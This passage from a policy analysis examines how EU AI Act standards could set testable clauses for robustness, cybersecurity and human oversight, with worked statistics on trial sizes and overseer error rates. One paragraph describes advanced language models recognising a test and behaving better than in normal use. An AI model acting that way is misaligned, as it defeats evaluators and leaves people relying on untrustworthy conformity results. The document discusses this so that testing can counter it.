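Time is also short. The quality management standard, EN 18286, took just under a year from the start of its enquiry to citation, even though it failed the national vote at the enquiry stage. At the same pace, a robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite it before the requirements for the listed uses apply in December 2027. The committee can presumably reuse much of the joint draft, and it could save some weeks by skipping the Formal Vote, but it would still have to start the enquiry about four months after opening the project.

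### What the international standards offer

JTC 21 doesn't have to invent test methods from nothing, because ISO and IEC have a series on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC 24029. As Tamponi and colleagues explain, its first part divides the methods into three groups:

- Statistical methods compare performance with and without disturbances over many test cases.
- Formal methods prove mathematically that the system meets a stated requirement, but only under restrictive assumptions.
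- Empirical methods rely on experiments, observation and expert judgement.

A formal proof might show that adding a month to an applicant's work experience never changes the score by more than one point. This would hold for every application the proof covers, including those nobody tested, but it wouldn't show how an unusual page layout affects the score. Statistical tests can cover far more kinds of variation, but they can't rule out a failure that the sample missed.

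The first part has little binding force. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) describes it as background on existing methods. It is also a technical report, which can't become a harmonised standard. The second part explains how to select and apply formal methods, but Europe had not adopted it when Tamponi and colleagues wrote.

The third part, on statistical methods, is more useful for writing requirements. ISO (2025) published a draft in December, and the ballot on it ran until 27 April 2026. Under this draft, the provider describes the conditions in which the system will work, identifies likely disturbances, and sets a threshold before testing. The provider then tests each disturbance separately where possible, and also tests meaningful combinations. It must justify any division of the results into groups, which makes it harder to hide a bad result by redrawing the groups.

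The system counts as robust in a given respect if the measured drop, or the share of failed tests, is below a threshold. The provider chooses that threshold based on the task, the context, existing knowledge and good practice, and must justify it in writing. A provider can therefore pass by choosing a loose threshold, as it can under the quality management standard.

The draft has two further gaps. It applies only to neural networks, so it doesn't cover a credit-scoring program built from decision trees. It also leaves the choice of disturbances to the provider, on the grounds that nobody can list them all. A provider of recruitment software could test it on CVs with typing errors but never on CVs from another country.

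In its first request, the Commission asked that any standard unable to cover every intended purpose at least offer a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the planned standards don't yet do this. A list of options would help inexperienced providers, but it could also let shrewd ones choose the easiest test. To prevent that, the standard would have to specify which option applies to each kind of system.

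One proposal combines a list of likely disturbances for each field with an online repository of tests and benchmarks that the standards organisations would keep up to date. Regular updates matter because benchmarks can become obsolete within months, while committees need to review standards only every five years. But the providers' contributions would be informative, not binding, so no system could fail for ignoring them. If the repository were binding, the organisations could change a legal benchmark without a national vote or a new citation. A workable compromise might be to fix the method in the standard and update only the test cases.

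### Defending against attackers

The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further along and went out for public enquiry in May 2026. Under the draft, which is listed in the iTeh Standards catalogue, the provider describes the conditions the system operates in, identifies threats and weaknesses, decides which risks are relevant, then selects, tests and documents defences. The draft covers five kinds of problem: corrupted training data, corrupted components from another developer, inputs designed to mislead the system, leaks of confidential information, and flaws in the model itself. It does not cover ordinary computer security, such as protecting the servers.

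For each of the five, the draft covers how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve an incident, and how to limit the damage. It also has sections on when to test during the system's life and on acceptance criteria for the results. Unlike the risk management draft, it has no normative references, so a company can follow it without buying other standards first.

The draft's scope includes "objective criteria" for deciding whether a defence is adequate. But its introduction lets a provider use another measure if a technique is "not reasonably attainable", as long as the provider justifies this in the technical documentation. Some flexibility makes sense, because defences against several kinds of attack are still immature. However, two assessors could easily disagree about what a company with ten employees can reasonably attain.

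A fixed performance limit would also be less useful for attacks than for natural disturbances, because a system can resist every known attack on the day of the test and fail against a new one a month later. Requiring providers to repeat the tests when a relevant new attack becomes known may protect people better than requiring a certain score at launch. Assessors could check compliance from dated records if the standard specified which new attacks require a retest and how soon the provider has to act.

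### How many trials show a low failure rate?

One method in ISO's draft compares the probability of failure with a critical level set in advance. Showing that this probability is low takes a surprising amount of testing. Manufacturers calculate the amount needed in the same way for heart valve inspection, and a simple approximation makes the calculation easy to apply.

Take a camera system that stops a machine when someone comes near. Suppose it may miss at most one approach in 1,000, or 0.1%. A laboratory stages n approaches, and the system detects them all. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this perfect result is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

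(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is probably below 0.1%, the laboratory needs about 3 / 0.001 = 3,000 approaches without a miss. After 100 such approaches, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3%. If the system misses some, the laboratory needs more approaches to support the same claim.

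| Missed approaches | 95% upper bound | Trials needed to show less than 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0/n | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | About 4,750 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | About 6,300 |

The laboratory has to choose one of these rows before it starts. Otherwise, a provider could keep extending or repeating the test until the system passed by chance. A system with a miss rate of 0.1% has about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a miss. If the provider runs the test 20 times and reports only the best result, the chance rises to 64%. A standard can prevent this by requiring providers to report every attempt.

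The perfect-score rule can also reject good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. A longer test that allowed a few misses would depend less on luck but cost more.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose the laboratory films 30 volunteers approaching the machine 100 times each. If the system recognises each person either every time or never, the laboratory has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10%. A standard allows this mistake if it specifies 3,000 trials but not how many people should take part.

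Each disturbance needs its own trials. If the committee chooses five, such as dust, glare and poor light, testing each one alone and in every pair takes 45,000 trials, at 3,000 for each of the 15 cases. Simulation can supply many of these cheaply if the simulated workers are realistic enough. A committee may therefore have to accept a weaker claim for rare combinations. Stating that weaker claim openly is better than requiring a rate of 0.1% and accepting 100 trials as proof.

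### When a good result stops applying

The bound applies only to the kinds of approach tested. Suppose the laboratory tested the camera system in summer, and in winter one approach in ten is by a worker in a dark hooded jacket. If the system misses 2% of those approaches, these misses alone bring the overall miss rate to 0.2%, twice the limit. The 3,000 summer trials were correct but didn't represent winter conditions. If 300 of them had involved such jackets, the system would have missed about six on average, and the laboratory would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

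A system's performance can also change when only its mix of users changes. ISO's draft gives the example of a system intended for equal numbers of men and women that in practice serves 80% men. Suppose a speech system understands 98% of men's commands and 90% of women's. It scores 94% with an even mix but 91.6% in a workplace where 80% of the users are women. If the provider reported separate scores for men and women, employers could calculate how well the system would work for their own staff.

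Updating the model creates a different problem, because the old trials tested the previous version. A new version may be better on average and still miss people the old one detected. Repeating 3,000 trials every month would take 36,000 trials a year. Reusing the same recordings would take less work, but developers would gradually adjust the system to them, making the results a worse guide to how it handles new situations. Under ISO's draft, providers should check the effect of even moving an unchanged network to different hardware, since differences in rounding can change its answers.

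Bisconti and Galisai accept that a full evaluation after every change could be too expensive. They want standards to distinguish what a provider can monitor continuously, what needs periodic tests, and which changes require a formal reassessment. This is sensible if the standard itself specifies those changes, because a provider would have a reason to define a "significant" change narrowly. For the camera system, the changes might include a new model version, a new type of camera, or a higher share of dark images than any in the test.

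ISO's draft requires providers to collect representative data regularly during use and check them against the original thresholds. Their own risk assessment determines how often they do this. Systems that keep learning need tests on both the old and the new data, so that the provider notices if, for example, learning about winter jackets has made the system worse in summer.

Monitoring works only if the provider can find out what the correct output was. A camera system doesn't record the people it fails to detect, so the provider needs a second sensor or a person who reviews the footage. Recruitment software is harder to monitor, because the employer rarely learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The software could get steadily worse at recognising good applicants without changing any figure available to the employer.

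### Do test results carry over to real use?

To find out whether a robustness test predicts performance in use, researchers would have to test many systems and compare the results with how those systems performed after installation. The hip implants that passed their wear test and then failed in patients show why this comparison matters. Researchers would also have to send the same system to several laboratories, with only the text of the standard, to check whether the laboratories get the same results.

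*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) reports a trial on the narrower question of what technical testing reveals that documents can miss. The researchers rebuilt a program that recognises emotions from faces, originally part of an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They assessed the program with a detailed questionnaire from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, improved it and assessed it again.

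In the first assessment, the researchers found too little data on race, age and other characteristics to judge whether the program treated people fairly. Technical tests during the improvement work then revealed further shortcomings in the documentation, test procedures and consistency of the program's performance. The final version was more accurate and met the questionnaire's criteria for reliability and fairness, the only two of the questionnaire's six areas that the researchers examined.

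This is useful evidence that a demanding questionnaire, combined with real tests, can make developers improve a system. It is weak evidence about the agreement test, because the same team rebuilt, improved and assessed the program. It also doesn't show that the improved program would work better with an audience, since the assessment relied on test data. Autischer and colleagues conclude that such questionnaires can't replace harmonised standards.

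Laboratories may find it especially difficult to agree when systems give varying answers. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that providers supply a ready-made test environment, list the parts of the system that behave randomly, and publish which functions they have not yet tested. The last suggestion would help buyers most. An employer could see, for instance, that nobody had tested the software on applications written in Polish.

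Testing also relies on a system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. Advanced language models can sometimes recognise a test, and may then behave better than they would in normal use. This hardly matters for a typical credit-scoring program, which turns a row of figures into a score and cannot tell a test from a real application unless its developer builds in a way to do so. It matters more for a recruitment agent based on a large language model, which could recognise a test if the made-up applicants have implausible careers. Laboratories can reduce the problem by using realistic applications and giving the agent the same tools and instructions it normally has.

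### Three ways to write a robustness clause

Recruitment software is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. A tester can avoid this problem by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the file format, the page layout or a single letter in a street name, and counting how often the software changes its decision. ISO's draft notes that such comparisons don't require anyone to label the right answers first.

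A committee could turn this test into a requirement in three ways:

- **Own limit:** The provider chooses the changes, sets and justifies a limit on how many decisions may differ, and shows that its software stays below it.
- **Declared result:** The provider makes the ten changes listed in the standard to 3,000 applications, selected as the standard prescribes, and declares the share of decisions that differ.
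- **Sector limit:** The provider uses the same fixed method, and no more than 1% of decisions may differ.

| Clause | Agreement | Failure | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Own limit | On the result, but not on the justification | Only providers that don't test or that miss their own limit | Depends on the limit |
| Declared result | Yes | Only providers that don't test or declare | Only if buyers or authorities act on the figure |
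| Sector limit | Yes | Yes | Plausible for arbitrary rejections |

The first clause is close to ISO's draft. A provider that expected 12% of decisions to differ could set the limit at 15%.

Under the second clause, a provider could declare 12% and still conform, but employers could compare that figure with a competitor's 2%. People buying cars and appliances use standard figures for fuel and electricity in much the same way. But drivers pay for their own fuel, while most of the harm from an arbitrary rejection falls on the applicant, not on the employer who chose the product. Some employers will care about missing good applicants or being sued, and others will buy the cheaper product.

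Only the third clause would keep the 12% product from conforming. That clause has to be as precise as the machinery limits, including in its statistics. If 24 of the 3,000 decisions differ, the measured rate is 0.8%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.1%. One assessor could compare the measured rate with the 1% limit and pass the software, while another could use the upper bound and fail it, so the committee has to specify which figure to compare with the limit.

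Even then, the limit would cover only one kind of harm. Software that consistently marked down women could pass, because it would do so whatever the page layout. The committee would also need limits on accuracy and bias, or it could expand the list of changes to include ones that reveal discrimination, such as swapping a man's first name for a woman's.

If Part 5 is as general as Part 4, a limit for recruitment would have to go into another document. A requirement to declare a result could fit into a general standard, with separate methods for text, images and tables of figures. The declared results would also help a committee set a limit later, because it could see what rate the better products already achieve. Under the first clause, each provider chooses its own changes, so nobody could compare the results, however many were published.

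## Can a standard make human oversight work?

Even a system that passes every robustness test will get some cases wrong, and Article 14 of the AI Act relies on people to catch those errors. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements.

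The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires the provider to enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar

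For remote biometric identification, the article adds the rule that two people must verify each match separately.

An assessor can test a stop button by pressing it, but it is much harder to check whether someone understands a system or doubts it at the right moments. The AI Act's wording on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because it only requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*. A recruiter can be aware of the bias and still approve the software's hundredth ranking of the day without opening the applications.

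### What the provider can't build in

Under Article 14, the provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A recital in the European Union's *AI Act Documents* gives operating limits that the system can't override as an example of a built-in measure. But most built-in measures work only if the deployer carries out its own duties.

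| The provider can supply | The deployer decides |
| --- | --- |
| A button that overrides a score | Whether staff get into trouble for using it |
| A screen that shows the evidence behind the score | How long staff have to read it |
| Training material | Who does the job, and whether they take the training |
| Alerts for unusual cases | Whether anyone is free to respond |

The deployer must also choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The same article leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources and sets no minimum time per case. The European Union's July 2026 amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, changed neither article, but it rewrote the Act's general duty on AI literacy, which now "does not require providers or deployers to guarantee any specific level" of literacy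 in any individual.

Poor working conditions can undermine human oversight even when a system is well designed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as an organisational problem first and an interface problem second, and argues that overriding the system must not harm the careers of staff who have throughput targets. If a recruiter has to clear 200 applications a day, every five-minute override counts against them. *Human oversight* (2025), part of the EU data protection supervisor's TechDispatch series, recommends sufficient time for review and stable, healthy and fair working conditions. A product standard can hardly require either, because it is the provider that follows the standard, and the recruiter works for a different organisation.

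### The draft on human oversight

According to CEN-CENELEC's entry in the German catalogue, the committee's draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment in Germany until 7 October. If the draft moves as fast as the quality management standard did, the Commission could cite it in late July 2027, provided the Commission has extended its request by then. That would be about four months before the requirements for the listed uses apply.

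CEN-CENELEC says its draft contains requirements and guidance, mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, and isn't specific to any sector. The national bodies sell the text, but the table of contents is free. Readers can get a fair idea from the headings of what kind of clause each one covers, but not of how strict it is.

| Subject of the section | Likely kind of clause | What decides whether it has any force |
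| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk scenarios, choice of measures, overload, review of assignments | Process requirement | Whether a poor choice of measure can fail |
| Reaction timeframe | Process requirement | Whether the provider has to derive the time from the danger |
| Limits on the risk left to deployers' measures | Process requirement, possibly a limit | How the draft expresses the limit |
| Testing for automation bias | Process requirement or test method | Whether the draft fixes the participants, cases and scoring |
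| Help with interpreting outputs, training material, instructions | Information to users | Whether anyone checks that users understand it |
| Disregard, override, reverse, safe state | Function the system must have | Whether the function works quickly enough |
| Blocking biometric matches that nobody has reviewed | Function the system must have | Whether staff can get round the block |

None of the headings refers to a performance limit. The functions in the last two rows don't fit neatly into this reference's four kinds of clause, but they resemble a limit with only two possible results, present or absent. Assessors would mostly agree on the result, and a system without an override would fail. However, an override can prevent harm only if someone uses it.

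The section on testing for automation bias could be the most valuable in the draft, since it deals with what people do and not only with what the provider tells them. But it takes up less than a page, because the section before it, on awareness of the bias, and the section after it also start on page 21. A complete test method, with rules for recruiting participants and scoring their answers, would hardly fit in that space, so the draft probably requires the provider to run some kind of test but lets the provider design it.

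The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories. In retrospective review, someone might check last month's rejected applications. In alert-triggered intervention, a person steps in when the system flags a case, and in continuous monitoring, someone watches the system as it runs. Another section covers systems for which real-time intervention is technically infeasible. The draft needs this section because nobody can veto a decision that takes effect within milliseconds, but a provider could also use it to avoid building a way to intervene.

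Biometric identification gets the most specific treatment, including a section on mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. The two-person rule works much better when they are. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, recognises 40% of false matches. If both must confirm a match and they judge independently, 36% of false matches get through (0.6 × 0.6). If the second reviewer goes along with the first, 60% do. The system could keep the reviewers independent by hiding the first verdict until the second person has entered theirs, and an assessor could check this quickly.

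For other uses, the committee has little reason to be so specific. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) called for oversight measures specific to certain AI systems "where justified". The Commission dropped this from its 2025 request, which a general text can satisfy without mentioning recruitment or credit.

ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), numbered 42105, covers the same subject. The draft was open for comment until February 2026. Its published scope includes all types of organisation, so it could help the deployers whom prEN 18229-3 barely reaches. But no system can fail guidance, and following it gives no presumption of conformity. The same is true of the *Human oversight guideline* that AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers as non-binding help until the harmonised standards are ready.

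### Do overseers catch errors?

An overseer can err by accepting a bad output or rejecting a good one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both errors among cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and members of the public, who received advice from an AI system. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases and the cadets in 3.9%, a difference too large to put down to chance. The cadets' training and experience may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways. They were not correspondingly more willing to accept correct advice. The experiment did not test whether people overlook a problem when the system fails to mention it.

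Oversight also depends on how much effort it takes to correct the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable attitude to AI. Standards writers like to require records, which can add to that work. If a clause made overseers write a reason for each override but let them approve with one click, it would improve the records but probably reduce the number of corrections.

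Overseers can also check an AI system's work and still miss errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people who supervised AI agents as the agents wrote code, some of which had hidden defects. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but they often did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. The study is small and covers one kind of work, but it is a reason to avoid any clause that accepts activity or a signed statement of confidence as proof of oversight.

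Agents are harder to oversee because the mistake may be in a step the overseer never sees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch such mistakes by reviewing outputs alone and have to supervise the agent while it works. For a recruitment agent, this would mean checking which websites it searches as well as the final shortlist.

Even if the software explains why it gave an applicant a low score, the recruiter may not spot a bad reason. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. Other designs, such as showing several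 possible answers instead of one, may work better. A clause that only requires an explanation could increase automation bias, so the committee should want evidence for each design before making it compulsory.

The evidence on workload is less direct, because it measures how much review a system needs rather than how badly people review when they have too much to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. At 1,000 cases a day and three minutes per review, that is about 20 hours of work a day for the first and 15 for the second. A buyer who saw only the accuracy figures would expect both systems to need the same number of reviewers.

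### When an overseer removes one error in a thousand

A simple invented example shows how these two kinds of mistake combine. Software sorts 1,000 job applications and gets 50 wrong. A recruiter checks every one. She corrects 20 of the 50 errors, which is 40%, but also overrides 19 of the 950 correct results, which is 2%. The number of errors left is

50 − 20 + 19 = 49

If each check takes two minutes, she has spent 33 hours to remove one error. Her oversight still looks healthy from the outside, because she overrode the software 39 times and nobody could accuse her of rubber-stamping.

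More generally, let E be the number of wrong outputs and C the number of correct ones. The overseer overrides a share d of the wrong outputs and a share f of the correct ones. Assuming that she always replaces a wrong output with the right one, oversight reduces the total only if

E × d > C × f, or d / f > C / E

Here C / E is 950 / 50 = 19, so the recruiter has to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one. She overrides 40% of wrong results and 2% of correct ones, which makes her 20 times as likely. The table shows what happens when one value changes.

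| Situation | Software's errors | Corrected | Added | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| The recruiter catches twice as many errors | 50 | 40 | 19 | 29 |
| She wrongly overrides 5 results instead of 19 | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Pressure of work halves the share she catches | 50 | 10 | 19 | 59 |
| Better software, same recruiter | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |

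In the last row, the software makes only 10 errors, and the same recruiter makes the result much worse because she has fewer errors to correct and more correct results to spoil. To avoid making it worse, she would have to be at least 99 times as likely to override a wrong result as a correct one. A provider that improves its software therefore can't assume that the old oversight measures still help.

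Choosing which cases she sees can help more than training her. Suppose the software flags 200 applications as uncertain, and these contain 40 of its 50 errors. If she checks only those, at the same rates, she corrects 16 errors and wrongly changes about 3 correct decisions, leaving about 37 errors with a fifth of the work. This only works if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong. A provider can measure that ability in the product, and a standard can set requirements for it.

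Counting errors equally is a simplification. If a radiologist's corrections are mostly missed tumours and her mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary second scans, 20 corrections may be well worth 19 mistakes. But if most of the 19 applicants whom the recruiter wrongly rejected were over 55, the total number of errors would fall by one even though discrimination got worse. A useful test result would therefore report both kinds of mistake separately and break them down by who was affected.

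### Can an oversight rule do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they assume people can oversee algorithms in ways that the evidence suggests they can't. He argues that these policies also make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, because a human is supposedly in charge, and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm. In the recruitment example, an employer could answer critics by pointing to a trained recruiter who checks every decision, and the recruiter would take the blame when an applicant complained.

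That shift of blame is plausible. VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) advises deployers to ensure that overseers are competent and "aware of their high level of responsibility" for using the system safely. An overseer who has twenty seconds per case and no say over her workload would bear that responsibility without being able to review cases properly.

Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it comes on top of the requirements for accuracy, data and risk management, so a provider can't lawfully sell a bad system just because someone watches it. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace this idea to the Commission's expert group on AI, which saw oversight as one safeguard among several and thought that more testing could make up for weaker oversight. The reply is right about the law, but under Article 9 the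 provider decides which measures reduce a risk to an acceptable level, and it can easily list human review of the output as one of them.

Green's own proposal suggests how to close it. He wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, and then submit that justification to democratic review. A standard could require the evidence by letting providers count oversight as a safeguard only to the extent that a trial has shown it to reduce errors. In the example, that would be at most one error in a thousand. No standard can replace the democratic review, because if the public objects to software deciding who gets an interview, better error rates for the overseers don't answer the objection.

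### A clause that an assessor could test

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight. An auditor can work through a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias. Or researchers can watch real overseers at work and measure whether they detect problems and intervene correctly. Checklists take little effort, but a provider can satisfy every item even if its overseers detect no problems. For example, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes questions for providers of recruitment software, and one is whether the interface is "designed to support effective oversight and reduce automation bias". That question is useful when designing the interface, but any provider can answer yes.

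The second approach is already familiar in medicine. Makers of medical devices run trials with representative users under IEC 62366-1, though that standard sets no failure threshold. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failure modes need direct evaluation. A clause for the AI Act could combine these ideas. An invented version might read:

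1. At least 30 people who do the relevant job shall review cases, after the training that the provider offers its customers and at the pace stated in the instructions for use.
2. The cases shall include errors that the system has really made, about as often as it makes them in use. Participants shall not know which cases these are.
3. The provider shall declare the share of errors that participants corrected and the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overrode, each with a 95% confidence interval.
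4. The provider shall not count oversight as a risk control unless the trial shows that it reduces errors.
5. If the system acts in real time, participants shall bring it to a safe state within the reaction time set in the risk assessment, in at least 95% of trials.

The second rule stops anyone from inflating the results by putting too many errors in the trial. If half the cases were wrong, participants would soon learn to distrust everything and would catch far more errors than they would in an ordinary week.

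The first rule lets a product standard address workload indirectly, because deployers must use a system according to its instructions. If the provider obtained its figures at 20 cases an hour and the instructions give that pace, a deployer that demands 100 can no longer rely on the figures, and an authority could ask whether it is following the instructions. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its staff, so the authority might lose that argument, but it could at least cite a specific pace.

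The fifth rule resembles the light-curtain formula for presses, but its stopping time includes a person's response. Suppose software controlling a water network sends a wrong command, and pipes begin to burst after ten minutes. If a participant takes four minutes to notice, one to decide and three to shut down the pumps, the trial succeeds with two minutes to spare. An alarm that nobody recognises, like the old melodies on hospital equipment, could use up those two minutes. The time limit depends on how soon the harm begins, so the same method can set different limits for different systems.

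A trial has to be large enough to show whether oversight helps. Suppose 30 recruiters each review 100 applications, and the system is wrong on 5% of them. The recruiters see 150 errors and 2,850 correct results. If they correct 40% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct results, the simple 95% intervals are roughly 32% to 48% and 1.5% to 2.5%. For every 1,000 applications, they would correct 16 to 24 errors and introduce 14 to 24 new ones. The trial couldn't show that oversight helps, so under the fourth rule the provider couldn't count it. The real uncertainty is larger, because one careless recruiter affects 100 cases.

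This clause comes about as close to passing all three tests as a requirement on human behaviour is likely to. Two assessors with the trial records should agree on whether the provider followed it. A provider would fail if it had relied on overseers as a safeguard and they achieved nothing. Among offices that work at a similar pace, a higher score should mean fewer wrong decisions.

### Who would object

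Providers would complain about the cost, with some reason. Langer and colleagues warn that such trials need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, that results may not carry over from one setting to another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the trials after updates or staff changes. The reviewing itself is affordable, since at three minutes per case the 3,000 reviews above would take one person 150 hours, or about a month. Designing and interpreting the trial would be harder for a ten-person company, so a ready-made protocol in the standard would help small firms more than freedom to design their own. Providers would also dislike declaring that customers' staff miss 60% of the errors, because the figure would come up in sales negotiations and in court.

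Employers who buy the software would object to the pace, because many buy it to save staff time. A supplier that recommended three minutes per application would lose sales to one that recommended thirty seconds. The declared figures would at least show how much less effective human oversight was at thirty seconds.

Trade unions have grounds for caution, though they might seem natural allies. The European Economic and Social Committee, in which employers and unions advise the EU, insists in *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* that standards "must not regulate or interfere with workers' rights, working conditions or collective bargaining". A maximum caseload in prEN 18229-3 would regulate working conditions, even if most overseers welcomed it. Requiring providers to report the pace of a trial is easier to defend, because it describes how they obtained their results. Unions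 would probably also want a guarantee that employers can't use planted errors to grade individual workers.

The hardest objection is that some errors cannot be planted. Langer and colleagues point out that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so a trial may have no agreed right answer. Discrimination may also be invisible in a single case. If software gives every applicant over 55 a slightly lower score, each decision can look reasonable, and a recruiter who reads one application at a time will not see the pattern. For this kind of harm, the trial would have to test whether reviewers can find the pattern in past decisions. The provider could give reviewers a month of decisions containing a known bias, along with the tools it sells to customers, and report how many reviewers found the bias.

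## What can be done if the standards are weak or late?

EU legislators have already postponed the law once because standards were late. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the requirements for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

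The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the Parliament's vote on the postponement to 16 June, and the new law took effect on 27 July, only six days before the original deadline. By then, companies that had prepared on time had already spent money that companies betting on a delay had saved.

### What the postponement bought

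The regulation's preamble attributes the change to delays in producing standards, common specifications and guidance, and in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for assessing products. Legislators might therefore have had to postpone the requirements even if JTC 21 had met its deadlines.

The case for waiting is strongest for small firms. In August 2026 a company with ten employees would have had to work out for itself what level of accuracy was "appropriate", pay for tests, and perhaps repeat them once a standard appeared. Authorities in two countries could also have judged the same software differently.

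Delay does the most harm through an exemption for systems already on sale. Suppose a company launches a recruitment program in November 2027. It can keep selling the same type and model after 2 December without meeting the new requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. A competitor that launches an identical program in January 2028 has to meet them all. Each month of delay adds systems that may stay outside the rules for years. Most software changes often, so many of these systems will lose the exemption. But the exemption gives companies a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the program fairer.

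Postponement also weakens the pressure on the committee. Companies and consultancies supply roughly half of JTC 21's members, and some of those companies benefit from delays to the requirements. There is no evidence that anyone stalled on purpose. The new dates are fixed, so another late draft won't move them automatically, but legislators could postpone them again. For medical devices, the Commission extended the deadline for its whole programme of standards by four years.

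### Refusing to cite a standard

The Commission can refuse to cite a weak standard, or cite it with a restriction. It has already rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the AI Act, and JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 for quality management instead. That rejection did little damage because there was still time to write another standard.

A refusal in autumn 2027 would be much harder. Providers would be weeks away from the new date, and governments would probably press the Commission to accept the standards it had. Committee members know this, so the threat of refusal becomes less credible as the date approaches. A refusal also achieves little on its own. For example, excavator makers still had no usable visibility clause eight years after the objection.

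The cost to firms depends on the product. Without a cited standard, a company that sells face-recognition software must pay a notified body to assess it. Some manufacturers of regulated products would lose the option to assess their own products, even if robustness were the only requirement not covered by a cited standard or common specifications.

If the Commission refused a standard, a company that sells recruitment software would still check its own product and would lose only the presumption of conformity for the requirement that the standard covers. Refusal therefore gives the Commission the least leverage over products that no outsider examines.

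### Rules that the Commission writes itself

Under Article 41 of the AI Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption of conformity as a cited standard. The European Commission's *Article 41* page gives the legal text, which sets these conditions:

- The Commission has requested a harmonised standard.
- The standards organisations have refused the request or missed its deadline, or their standards don't comply with it or don't sufficiently address fundamental rights.
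- The Commission has not cited a standard that covers the requirement, and doesn't expect to within a reasonable period.

For robustness and oversight, the organisations missed the August 2025 deadline, so only the last condition is in doubt, because the Commission can always say that it expects a standard soon. Under the same condition, if the Commission cites a weak standard on oversight to meet the December 2027 date, it must withdraw the citation before it can adopt common specifications on the points that standard covers.

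The Commission also has to inform the committee that deals with standards, consult the Act's advisory forum, and submit the text to a committee of member states.

In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission wrote that it was "not planning to develop common specifications". It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, and would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate. According to MLex's *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*, officials told EU lawmakers the same. The Commission appears not to have changed its position since. The July amendment calls the timely availability of standards, common specifications, guidance and codes of practice important, but doesn't oblige the Commission to write common specifications.

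The Commission could draft specifications now for one or two uses and drop them if the standards turned out well. If it waited and then received an inadequate oversight standard in summer 2027, it would have only a few months to write, consult on and adopt a replacement, which is too little time.

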